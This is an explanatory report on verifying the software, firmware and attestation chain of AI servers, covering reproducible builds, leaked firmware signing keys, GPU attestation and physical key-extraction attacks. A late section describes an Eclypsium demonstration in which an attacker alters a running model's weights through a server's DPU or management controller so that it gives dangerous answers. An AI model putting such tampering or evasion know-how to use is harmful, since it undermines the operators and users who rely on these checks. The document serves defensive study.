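Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tried this comparison on NixOS, another Linux distribution. At first the two builds of version 5.6.1 were identical, because the backdoor activated only when xz was built as a Debian package or as an RPM package, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use. When he imitated those conditions, the library built from the archive grew from 210 to 258 kilobytes and contained a function known from analyses of the attack. Malka acknowledges that he would have found nothing without this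 change, because the backdoor was not active in NixOS's own copy of xz.

The comparison can expose only differences between the archive and the repository. If Jia Tan had also put the build instructions into the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. Someone reading the repository might still have noticed the backdoor, and hiding the instructions in the archive made that less likely.

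Distributions could also compare the archives with the repository without building anything, but harmless differences are common because maintainers add generated files such as manuals and configuration scripts. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, calls auditing them by hand hard and boring. PostgreSQL, a database project, now produces its archives reproducibly, so anyone can regenerate them from the repository. Debaudit, a service whose launch longform.social covers, checks whether Debian's source packages are faithful to their origins.

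Rebuilders also have to know which source to use. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing tool, macaron followed the signed build record to the source revision that had started the release process. A later revision changed the version number, so macaron built 1.5.1 instead. The mistake was harmless, and macaron's developers have fixed it. An attacker could exploit the same uncertainty by moving a version label in a repository after publication, so a rebuilder should record the exact revision as well as the label.

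### The compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. It also recognises when it is compiling its own source code and inserts both behaviours into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, yet each new compiler built with the old one inherits the backdoor.

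Reproducible builds do not protect against a subverted compiler. Bit-identical output normally requires every rebuilder to use the same compiler version, so if that compiler is subverted, they will all produce the same backdoored program. Their matching results may even lend the program false support.

Malka calls such an attack completely undetectable in theory. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which he set out in full in his 2009 dissertation, can detect it if a second compiler is available. The tester starts with the suspect compiler A, its public source S and an unrelated compiler T, and compiles S with T to get a compiler, X. X's bytes differ from A's because T generates different instructions, but X should behave as S specifies. The tester then compiles S with X to get Y, and compares Y with A.

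If A is a faithful translation of S and was itself built by a compiler made from S, then A and X generate the same output from the same input because they follow the same rules, and Y is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, Y lacks it and the digests differ. T can have bugs, or even an unrelated backdoor, as long as it does not corrupt this compilation in a way that reproduces A. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, the main free compiler.

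The test needs a compiler whose output is deterministic and whose own build is reproducible. Such a compiler has not always been available. Malka sampled 17 revisions of NixOS's package collection from 2017 to 2023 and found that GCC failed to rebuild identically from 2017 through 2021. A match also doesn't rule out a visible backdoor in S, so somebody still has to read it.

Bootstrappable builds remove the need for an existing compiler. The builder starts with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte (357 bytes in the Guix distribution). That program builds a very simple assembler, which builds a more capable one, and further steps lead to a modern compiler. Each step uses only source code and the tools from earlier steps. Reviewers still have a lot to read. *Reproducible Builds in October 2025* (Lamb, 2025) describes how the chain that uses GNU Mes, a small compiler written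 for this purpose, also includes GCC 2.95.3 and version 2.2.5 of the GNU C library, both more than twenty years old.

Bootstrapping can also restrict the choice of source. NixOS builds xz early in its bootstrap chain. Building xz from the repository requires autoconf, which depends on xz, so NixOS used the release archive to avoid this circular dependency. That exposed it to Jia Tan's version of the source. Malka proposes building xz a second time from the repository, once the chain is complete, and comparing the two builds.

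Neither method tests the processor or the operating system on which all these steps run.

### The rebuilders

Suppose that an attacker has compromised each of three rebuilders with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the attacker controls all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Now add a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all three run, which has a probability of 0.02 and compromises every one of them. The probability becomes

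0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098,

or about 0.021, which is 21 times higher. Adding two more rebuilders reduces the independent part to almost nothing but leaves the total at about 0.020. Spending the same effort on removing the shared cause would achieve far more.

An attacker who controls several rebuilders can easily coordinate a false match. The vendor's digest is public, so each compromised rebuilder can report it as its own result without building anything.

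In practice, rebuilders share much of their software. Levsen counted five or six installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, all running the same program, rebuilderd. The Debian installations recreate the original build environment, including the compiler, from Debian's own packages. Levsen urged his audience to set up more, asking whether they wanted to put all their trust in him. More operators would protect users if he were dishonest, but a flaw in rebuilderd would affect the new installations too.

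Dietrich and White found that Macaron and oss-rebuild chose the same repository and revision for 96.3% of the releases that both rebuilt. This agreement is some evidence against simple mistakes, but both tools use metadata supplied by the package's publisher, so a false entry could lead both to the same wrong source.

### The copy that users receive

Rebuilders test the copy they download, but a user may receive a different one. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for Signal, a messaging app. When a store changes an app before delivering it, the developer's digest no longer matches what users install. Rebuilders would also miss a version signed for only one customer, unless that customer compared digests with them.

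Few users will do this by hand. Debian offers a small program that reports how many of a machine's installed packages rebuilders have reproduced. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages had not been reproduced. An early tool called repro-threshold, announced on the project's mailing list, connects rebuilders' results to Debian's package installer. Levsen lists using transparency logs to share and compare such results as future work. A matching file on disk does not establish what a remote server is running, which requires remote attestation.

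### Which parts of an AI system outsiders can rebuild

All of this assumes that outsiders have the source. For AI systems that run on GPUs, they have only part of it.

| Component | Is the source public? | What an outside rebuild could check |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, JAX, vLLM and llama.cpp, which train or run models | Yes | The program, although GPU versions for NVIDIA chips need closed tools |
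| NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs | Yes | The library, with the same limit |
| NVIDIA's driver modules for the Linux kernel | Yes, since 2022 | The modules |
| The rest of NVIDIA's CUDA driver, and the cuBLAS and cuDNN mathematics libraries | No | Nothing beyond whether two copies are identical |
| AMD's Linux driver and ROCm libraries | Mostly | Most of the software outside the firmware |
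| libtpu, the library that runs programs on Google's TPU chips | No | Nothing beyond whether two copies are identical |
| GPU firmware from NVIDIA and AMD | Mostly not | Nothing beyond whether two copies are identical |

Public source code doesn't guarantee an identical rebuild. PyTorch's standard packages contain compiled components, and Dietrich and White had to exclude packages of that kind. *Free software activities in September 2025* (Lamb, 2025) lists patches Lamb submitted for reproducibility problems in several programs, including llama.cpp. Nobody appears to have published a rate of bit-for-bit rebuilds for the GPU versions of the main frameworks. Debian's 97% is a poor estimate for them because most Debian packages don't involve GPUs.

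NVIDIA's closed compiler tools also bring back Thompson's problem. Everyone who compiles PyTorch for NVIDIA chips uses NVIDIA's ptxas program to turn intermediate code into GPU instructions. If ptxas inserted a backdoor, their builds would still match. Diverse double-compiling can't help, because it requires the compiler's source code, which NVIDIA keeps closed. NVIDIA could let an outside laboratory read and rebuild the tools under a confidentiality agreement. Buyers would then depend on that laboratory, which would still be better than depending on NVIDIA alone.

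Reproducible builds mostly do not apply to model weights, though buyers can often repeat format conversion and quantisation. Cesarano and Monperrus note that conversion typically gives identical output.

Outsiders can rebuild NVIDIA's open kernel modules, but the modules depend on closed firmware. This firmware runs on a small processor inside the GPU and does much of the work that drivers once did on the main processor. Rebuilding the modules does not show anything about how NVIDIA made the firmware.

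Rebuild statistics can count a package as reproducible even when its firmware was not compiled from source. Reproduce.debian.net covers Debian's main collection and its section for closed firmware, which includes files for NVIDIA and AMD graphics chips. The source package for closed firmware already contains the finished files, and building it largely consists of copying them into place. A matching rebuild therefore shows only that Debian passed on the files it received from the vendor.

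## Signed firmware

Outsiders cannot rebuild closed firmware, so a buyer's main evidence about it is the vendor's signature. The device usually checks that signature itself, when it starts or accepts an update. A server's normal startup is therefore evidence that the vendor approved its firmware, but only under conditions that have failed in practice.

### The firmware in an AI server

| Firmware | What it does | Location | What reinstalling the operating system replaces |
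|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware (UEFI, still often called the BIOS) | Starts the main processor and loads the operating system | Flash chip on the motherboard | Nothing |
| CPU microcode | Breaks complex instructions into simpler internal steps | Inside the processor, with patches in the boot firmware and the operating system | The operating system's copy of the patches |
| Management controller firmware | Lets administrators run the server remotely | The controller's own flash chip | Nothing |
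| GPU firmware | Starts the GPU and manages its work | Flash chip on the GPU board, with further parts in the driver package | The parts in the driver package |
| Network card firmware | Handles traffic to and from the server | Flash chip on the card | Nothing |

Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the server's disks but not the separate flash chips that hold most firmware. Microcode patches are a partial exception. The processor loses them when it resets, so the boot firmware or the operating system must reload them at every start.

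The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the hardest of these to clean. It is a small computer with its own processor, memory and network connection, and it runs even while the server is switched off. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, a conference talk on these controllers, points out that replacing a server's disks does not remove malicious BMC firmware. An update may not remove it either, and the failure can go unnoticed because the controller reports its own version number. iLOBleed, a malicious program that researchers found in HPE's controllers in 2021, faked the installation of updates and remained in place.

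### Secure boot, link by link

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that begins with code in the chip's read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. The code accepts only signatures that match a public key, which the manufacturer also stores in the chip, either in full or, to save space, as a digest. The digest is often in fuses, tiny circuits that the factory can set once and nobody can reset.

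Suppose a controller's fuses hold the digest 7b1c. Its flash chip contains the vendor's public key, a bootloader (the program that starts the rest of the system), and the bootloader's signature. When the power comes on, the controller's read-only code computes the digest of the public key and compares it with 7b1c. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature, and runs the bootloader if the signature is valid. The bootloader checks the next stage in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.

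If an intruder alters the bootloader, it fails the signature check. If she signs the altered bootloader with her own key and puts the matching public key on the flash chip, the signature is valid, but the device stops before checking it because the key's digest is no longer 7b1c. The read-only code and the fuses are the root of trust.

The chain covers only the stages that the device checks. Ivanov, a researcher at the firmware security company Binarly, examined a server motherboard that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust for its BMC. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reports that the board checked the BMC's bootloader at start-up but not the kernel, the core of the controller's operating system, so a successful start was no evidence about the kernel.

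Even where every stage is covered, the inference "it booted, so the vendor approved this code" has four premises:

- The vendor's private key has stayed private.
- The code that checks signatures is correct.
- The device holds the right public key.
- The device refuses old versions with known flaws.

Without the fourth premise, a rollback to older signed firmware would succeed, as it does with signed model files, and a successful start would show only that the vendor approved the code at some point.

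### Leaked signing keys

On many Intel machines, Boot Guard checks the boot firmware against a key whose digest the manufacturer has fused into the hardware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes three leaks of the matching private keys. In one, in October 2022, a GitHub account published five keys along with other firmware files, affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In another, in 2023, a ransomware group released data stolen from the manufacturer MSI. The data included four Boot Guard keys, for 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images.

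The third leak, in 2025, did not require a break-in, because a firmware update for Clevo devices contained two private keys, embedded in a program and stored unencrypted in some files. Binarly, where Matrosov and Pagani work, found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on the same keys, though Gigabyte customers would have had no reason to follow news about Clevo.

Manufacturers can use new keys in new products, but they cannot easily change the fuses in machines already sold, so those machines keep accepting firmware signed with a leaked key. Matrosov and Pagani scanned Binarly's collection and found that some firmware released in 2025 still relied on keys from the earlier leaks.

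### AMD's microcode check

AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode patches signed by AMD. In September 2024, Google's security team told AMD that it could make the processors accept Google's own patches. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the advisory Google published in February 2025.

The researchers did not need AMD's private key, because the error was in how the processor computed digests. AMD's check used CMAC instead of a cryptographic hash function. CMAC is meant for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can make two different files produce the same result. Every processor had to contain the key. In a later post, Solar Designer quotes Google's finding that AMD used an example key printed in a US government standards document for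 the first generation of its Zen processors through at least the fourth.

As a demonstration, the team made a processor's random-number instruction always return 4. They also made it mark each result as invalid so that correctly written software would ignore it.

The attack requires administrator access to the physical machine, outside any virtual machine. A company that runs its own software on its own servers already trusts its administrators with most of what the attack could give them. The flaw mattered more to customers who rent "confidential" virtual machines on AMD processors, because those are meant to protect their data from the machine's administrator.

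In December 2024, AMD gave manufacturers a fix that replaced the weak function with a secure hash. AMD's bulletin lists server processors from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series, although AMD added the newest generation, Zen 5, only in April 2025. *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC, repeats AMD's statement that AMD had received no reports of attacks. Customers who rent confidential machines can confirm the fix through remote attestation, which the next section covers.

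The fix reaches a server only when its manufacturer issues new boot firmware and the operator installs it. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an operating system update cannot fully solve the problem. A machine with old boot firmware cannot verify microcode patches in AMD's new signature format. Updated Linux kernels therefore give it the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, so it also misses later fixes for unrelated flaws.

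### Test keys in shipped products

UEFI Secure Boot extends the chain from the boot firmware to the operating system. It keeps one list of allowed signers and digests and another of forbidden ones. Whoever controls the Platform Key, the scheme's master key, can change both lists.

Each manufacturer is supposed to create its own Platform Key. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many of them, included a test key in its sample code, and some manufacturers never replaced it. Binarly's *PKfail*, which disclosed the problem in July 2024, found the test key, whose certificate contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", in hundreds of products. The private half of one such key had leaked in 2023, so anyone who found it could approve their own start-up code on the affected machines.

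The warning in the certificate did not stop any product from starting. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, explains that UEFI only checks keys against the device's own database and does not interpret labels. AMI told the centre that it supplied test keys for development, not production. Phoenix, a competitor, said that every independent firmware supplier had at some time had a customer who failed to replace them.

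The affected products included Fujitsu data centre servers. Supermicro told CERT/CC that its latest boot firmware no longer had the problem, while Intel said it no longer supported the products listed. Microsoft and partners released a tool that replaces the key on existing machines, but older machines remain exposed until someone updates them. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year, which suggests manufacturers have stopped making this mistake in new products.

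Binarly found a similar label in the BMC firmware of some Supermicro servers, where a certificate read "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST". Supermicro rejected the report, saying that nobody had leaked the private key and that it guarded it as closely as its production keys. Matrosov and Pagani accept the first point but dispute the second, partly because the production certificates are valid for a shorter time and appear to come from dedicated security hardware. This is a weaker case than PKfail because no leak is known, but customers have to rely on Supermicro's own account of how well it protects the key.

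### Supermicro's update checks and old versions

A BMC also checks signatures when an administrator installs an update. In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed that some of its BMCs could accept altered firmware as genuine. The signature algorithm was sound, but the checking code relied on the uploaded file's own description of which parts the signature covered. Supermicro credits the discovery to Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's security research team.

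Supermicro needed three attempts to fix this. Binarly bypassed the first fix and found a related flaw in other boards, and Supermicro disclosed both problems in September 2025. Binarly then bypassed the second set of fixes too. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) reviewed the third set, released in January 2026, and concluded that it resolved the problem. Even an operator who installed every update promptly would have had a faulty check for about a year after the first disclosure.

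An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use these flaws, but altered firmware would remain after the operator changed the password or rented the server to somebody else. MITRE's public record for one of the last two flaws, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, includes a January 2026 assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation.

Supermicro's boards also illustrate the fourth premise. Anti-rollback protection normally uses a minimum version number that the device can raise but never lower. If version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7, the device raises the minimum to 8 and then refuses version 7, even though its signature is still valid. The owner cannot go back to version 7 if version 8 is also faulty, which is one reason to use the mechanism sparingly.

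In 2025, Ivanov found that he could replace BMC firmware version 01.04.15 with the older 01.02.33 on one Supermicro board. The January 2026 fixes block such downgrades on the two boards he examined, but only because the new code rejects the layout of older images. Supermicro still signs with the same keys, so the old images' signatures remain valid. Ivanov recommends changing the keys too. He also notes that on one board the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder who already had full control of the BMC might bypass them.

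UEFI Secure Boot blocks old programs using a list of forbidden digests, which works only if the list is complete. Matrosov and Pagani compared Microsoft's list with the one on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, and found that the Forum's list was missing some entries. Manufacturers who used the Forum's list left their devices open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

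### NVIDIA's study of management controllers

NVIDIA builds complete AI servers under the name DGX, but it doesn't write all of their firmware. Its security team examined AMI's MegaRAC, baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware that many server makers use, and first presented the results in the 2023 DEF CON talk *Breaking BMC*. The team had no source code, so it worked from a copy of the firmware taken from a device. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities, including memory errors and poor handling of passwords, and nine working attacks. The firmware lacked several protections against memory errors that are standard in modern software.

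The team used the BMC to take control of the server's main operating system without a user account on it. The team also showed that the BMC could change settings on the flash chip that holds the server's boot firmware, and used this to switch off Secure Boot. The main processor's chain of signatures therefore depended on a second computer running AMI's firmware, even if the operator had chosen NVIDIA for its security record.

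In an AI cluster, servers of the same model are likely to have the same flaw, and administrators manage them over a common network. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give hidden access to a whole fleet. NVIDIA gave AMI its findings so that AMI could fix the flaws for all its customers, and published its own vulnerability notices at the same time so that NVIDIA's customers could act sooner.

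In January 2024, NVIDIA patched another flaw, this one in the BMC of its DGX A100, that allowed an attacker to run code without logging in, according to Eclypsium (2024), which sells monitoring for such equipment. In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NVIDIA advises operators to keep BMCs on isolated networks, but Moore's 2026 internet scan found 83,659 devices that it classified as BMCs.

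These cases tell a buyer little about GPU firmware, which NVIDIA documents less publicly and outsiders have studied less. The BMC communicates with GPUs and network cards over an internal management connection. Moore says that nothing on this connection authenticates the components, so a BMC with properly signed firmware may still accept false information from a counterfeit card.

### Vendor approval, defects and hidden functions

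If all four premises hold, the buyer knows that the vendor approved this firmware and has not withdrawn it, but approved firmware can still have defects. Binarly found a serious memory error in a program that Microsoft had signed with the key it uses for other companies' start-up software. Many machines trust this key by default, and an attacker could use the program to get around Secure Boot on any of them. A more careful signature check would not have caught the error, because the signature was genuine.

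Large customers sometimes find defects that the vendor missed. In June 2026, Supermicro credited CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU servers, with finding a flaw in its BMC firmware that could permanently compromise the controller. Smaller customers seldom have a team able to do this work, and even a good team can't show that it has found every defect.

A signature doesn't rule out deliberately hidden functions either. The MegaRAC firmware that NVIDIA examined had an undocumented interface through which a logged-in user could read and change the memory of a program running on the controller. NVIDIA treated it as a vulnerability. Nothing in its account suggests that AMI meant any harm, and the interface could easily be a leftover debugging tool. But a programmer who wanted a backdoor might write much the same code, and AMI's signature would be equally valid. A change made by an insider,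 or by the vendor under a court order, would also pass the signature check.

People outside the vendor must examine the code to find such functions, but vendors largely prevent this for microcode. In *CustomProcessingUnit*, a study of Intel's microcode, Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) note that manufacturers keep the details confidential and encrypt their patches as well as signing them. Encryption makes forgery harder, but it also stops independent auditors from reading what the vendor has approved.

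Companies that pass firmware on to customers may know little about it. In *CVE-2024-56161*, its notice on the AMD flaw, Red Hat says it has very limited or no visibility into the firmware files that other vendors supply, and that in most cases it merely releases them. A Red Hat signature on a package of AMD's microcode would therefore not mean that Red Hat had reviewed the microcode.

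## Reference measurements and remote attestation

Secure boot's signature checks don't show outsiders which approved version a device is running, or whether it made the checks at all. To provide this information, a device with measured boot records the digest of each component before starting it, and later signs the record. In remote attestation, another party compares this record with a baseline, a list of the values the device should show. Customers who rent a server and never see it have little other evidence of what it is running.

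### Measured boot

A server can use both secure boot, which stops the machine when a check fails, and measured boot, which lets it continue. With measured boot alone, a server with malicious firmware starts normally, but its record doesn't match the baseline.

The record is a single value in a register, a small store inside protected hardware. Resetting the machine sets the register to zero. After that, software can change it only through one rule:

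new register = H(old register || digest of the next component)

H is a hash function, and || means writing one value after the other. Because each new value depends on the old one, software can add to the record but cannot erase or reorder earlier entries.

In a toy version, digests have two digits, and H divides a four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The machine starts a bootloader, then a kernel, then a driver. In the right-hand column, an intruder has replaced the kernel.

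| Stage | Genuine machine | Machine with an altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader, digest 41 | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Kernel, digest 27 or 72 | 4127 gives 53 | 4172 gives 01 |
| Driver, digest 63 | 5363 gives 28 | 0163 gives 66 |

The driver is the same on both machines, but the final values differ because the altered kernel changed the register before the driver was measured.

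The bootloader measures the kernel before running it, so a malicious kernel's digest is already in the register when the kernel starts. The kernel can still add false entries to try to return the register to 28. This is easy in the toy version, where adding an entry of 24 gives 6624, which leaves a remainder of 28. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, no existing computer could find an entry that works.

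A verifier can tell from the final value that something changed, but not what. The machine therefore keeps a log of the separate digests, which needs no special protection. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and if the result matches the register's value, the log is accurate and the verifier can see that the kernel differs. Nothing earlier can measure the code that takes the first measurement, so that code is part of the root of trust.

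### Attesting an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The feature is meant to let customers run a model on somebody else's server without its operator being able to read or change the data or the weights. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) points out that the GPU cannot provide this protection alone and needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine holds the sensitive data before passing it to the GPU over an encrypted link.

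Before sending anything secret, the customer checks the GPU. The verifier chooses a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU must include the nonce in its report, so an operator can't replay an old report from before someone altered the machine.

The GPU then signs a report containing the nonce and its measurements. The signing key derives from a device key that NVIDIA burns into each chip's fuses during manufacture. A chain of certificates accompanies the report and links the signing key to NVIDIA. The verifier checks the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. If the chain is sound and the signature is valid, the verifier knows that a key belonging to a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed this report after the challenge was sent.

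Next the verifier downloads two baselines, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. NVIDIA generates them as part of its driver and VBIOS builds, signs them and hosts them online. The sample in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, for driver version 590.16, is a list of numbered entries, each with space for one or more SHA-384 digests and a flag for whether the entry is active. The verifier checks NVIDIA's signature on each baseline and confirms that no entry number is active in both.

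Finally, the verifier compares the GPU's measurements with the baselines and produces a result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the outcome of each check separately, so a customer can see whether a failure came from an expired certificate, a missing baseline or a measurement that didn't match. The result also includes the driver and VBIOS versions and shows whether secure boot and debugging were enabled.

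Customers should check those versions even when the verdict is favourable, because the verifier chooses the baseline for whichever version the GPU reports. A GPU with an old, flawed driver can therefore match the old driver's baseline, unless NVIDIA has revoked that baseline's certificate. Customers can avoid this rollback problem by setting a minimum version.

### Who supplies the evidence

| Part of the check | Who supplies it | Could the customer replace it? |
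|---|---|---|
| Random challenge | The customer or the verifier | Yes |
| Device certificate | NVIDIA | No |
| News of revoked certificates | NVIDIA | No |
| Baselines for driver and VBIOS | NVIDIA | Only by measuring a GPU the customer already trusts |
| Comparison and verdict | NVIDIA's cloud service, or software on the customer's own machine | Yes |

NVIDIA says that attestation gives "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic and unmodified. The confirmation is independent of the server's operator, which is what most cloud customers need, but not of NVIDIA. A successful check shows that the GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's list, but it doesn't show that the listed firmware is harmless. If NVIDIA added a hidden function under a court order, the firmware would still pass, because NVIDIA's build would produce a matching baseline.

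Using another company's verifier may add little independent checking. Intel sells an attestation service that can cover a confidential virtual machine and its GPU together, but Intel forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and relies on NVIDIA's verdict. The customer receives a token from Intel, which has not assessed the GPU itself.

Running the comparison locally protects a customer against a false verdict from NVIDIA's service, whether accidental or deliberate, though the certificates and baselines still come from NVIDIA. The IETF's wiki describes the baseline service as public, so customers could also compare the baselines they each receive, which would help expose one made for a single target.

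Outsiders can't easily audit the components that produce an attestation report, because most of the relevant firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University therefore studied NVIDIA's H100 by intercepting messages between its software and its internal processors. They could not determine for certain which internal processor produces the report. NVIDIA attributes the job to one processor in a talk and to another in its patents. Gu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it shows how little of the root of trust NVIDIA has publicly documented.

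### Baselines from altered machines

Many components in a server have no signed baseline from their vendor, or have one that the operator's tools can't use. Operators then often measure a new server when it arrives, treat the result as the baseline, and raise an alarm if later measurements differ.

Suppose a data centre receives 200 identical servers, and somebody altered the management controllers of all of them at the assembly plant. The operator measures the first server and uses it as the baseline. The other 199 match, and continue to match every day afterwards. The system would raise an alarm if the firmware later changed, even if the new firmware were clean.

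Measuring servers from different batches or suppliers helps if the attacker reached only some of them. A vendor's baseline is better because it was made before the servers shipped. But NVIDIA generates its baselines during the build, so an intruder in the build system, like the one at SolarWinds, could alter the firmware and its baseline together. Outsiders can't rebuild the GPU firmware to check, because its source is closed.

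### Components that nobody measures

A baseline can't detect a change in something the device never measures, and a measurement's name can be misleading about what it covers. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs on the main processor. The GPU still passed attestation, including the check against the "driver" baseline.

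A reply in the thread explains that the driver package contains firmware, which the kernel module loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures this firmware but not the module itself. The module helps negotiate the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, so a malicious one could leak them. Anyone relying on the attestation result must therefore verify the module separately, usually by including it in the measurement of the confidential virtual machine. The developer also asked whether outsiders can work out the expected values without querying a GPU, but the reply gives no method.

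NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the company's network cards and data processing units (DPUs), which are small computers that handle a server's networking and storage. It limits the baseline to measurements that affect the device's security. This is sensible because some values change harmlessly, but it leaves NVIDIA to decide which measurements matter.

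The GPU's measurements also leave out the model weights. NVIDIA lists hardware settings, firmware, start-up and runtime states, and driver microcode, so a GPU can pass every check while running a model that someone has replaced. To rule this out, the software in the virtual machine has to compute a digest of the weights as it loads them and add it to the record, and the customer has to compare that digest with one from the developer.

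### Changes after start-up

A measurement describes a component at the moment the device hashed it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. If an attacker exploits a flaw in that software an hour later, the register still holds the same value, so a new report with a fresh nonce will contain the same measurement as the first.

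Attackers can also change data in memory without modifying any program. Rowhammer attacks do this by accessing some memory cells so intensively that bits can flip in neighbouring ones. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes how University of Toronto researchers used this method on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card common in AI work, to corrupt data that the driver trusted and take control of the whole system. The file on disk and the firmware would have matched their baselines throughout. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit and detect two, but it isn't a complete defence. NVIDIA said it might update a July 2025 security notice to cover the new possibilities.

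Repeating the attestation is worthwhile for states that the GPU measures while running. NVIDIA's list includes some of these states, but measuring them would not reveal a few changed bits among billions of weights. An operator could rehash the weights in memory at intervals. Faster GPU hashing of the kind Gan and Ghodsi propose would reduce the overhead, but an attacker who controls the machine could interfere with this check too.

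### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of how an attacker could change a model's answers through the hardware around it. NVIDIA cooperated in the work. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents the attack as one that traditional security controls would not detect. The fullest press account is a CNN report published by Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

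The attacker starts on a network that can reach the server's DPU or its baseboard management controller. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change the server's memory without going through the main processor's operating system. Eclypsium used this access to alter the weights of a running model. In one test, this made the model assign a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, according to the researchers, and the user had no sign of it.

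A signed model file would not have helped, because the weights were correct when the server loaded them. The GPU's start-up measurements would not have helped either if the attacker changed only the weights in memory.

The attack also requires certain security settings to be off, and NVIDIA told CNN that strong protections on memory access can block it. NVIDIA added that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside specialists who reviewed the work for CNN, agreed that the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, and saw no reason to doubt the results. An earlier talk by Lyakhov, an Eclypsium researcher, had already shown how to bypass secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField 3 DPU and attack the host's memory from the DPU, so the new part is the effect on a model's answers.

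Confidential computing should block this route. Gu and colleagues explain that such systems treat attached devices as untrusted and deny them direct access to a confidential virtual machine's private memory. Attestation is therefore useful for checking that this protection is on, even though it would not detect the change to the weights.

Both companies have something to sell. Eclypsium markets a product that monitors the firmware of GPU servers. It joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA had launched a security platform against such attacks a month before the demonstration. These commercial interests are a reason for caution about how common such attacks are likely to be, and the demonstration offers no evidence on that question. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the attack works, given the outside reviews.

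### Physical attacks and stolen attestation keys

All the checks so far assume that the keys that sign reports stay inside the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that an attacker can extract these keys from current server processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the parts cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail works on servers with DDR5 memory, while two similar attacks published a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted servers with the older DDR4.

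Intel and AMD encrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Researchers have used such patterns to recover secret keys, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign any measurements they like. The verifier cannot tell the false report from a real one, because the signature is valid and the certificate is genuine. The researchers also used stolen keys against NVIDIA's confidential computing, without breaking the GPU. A customer relies on the processor's report to know that the GPU is serving a protected virtual machine, so an attacker who can forge that report can run the workload with no protection.

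SecurityWeek notes that TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media, and both companies regard such physical attacks as outside what their products are designed to resist. That position is consistent with their documentation but fits poorly with how others describe the technology. Georgia Tech's page on *TEE.fail* describes a promise of privacy and integrity for data on remote servers that users do not control, yet the company that runs such a server has physical access to it every day.

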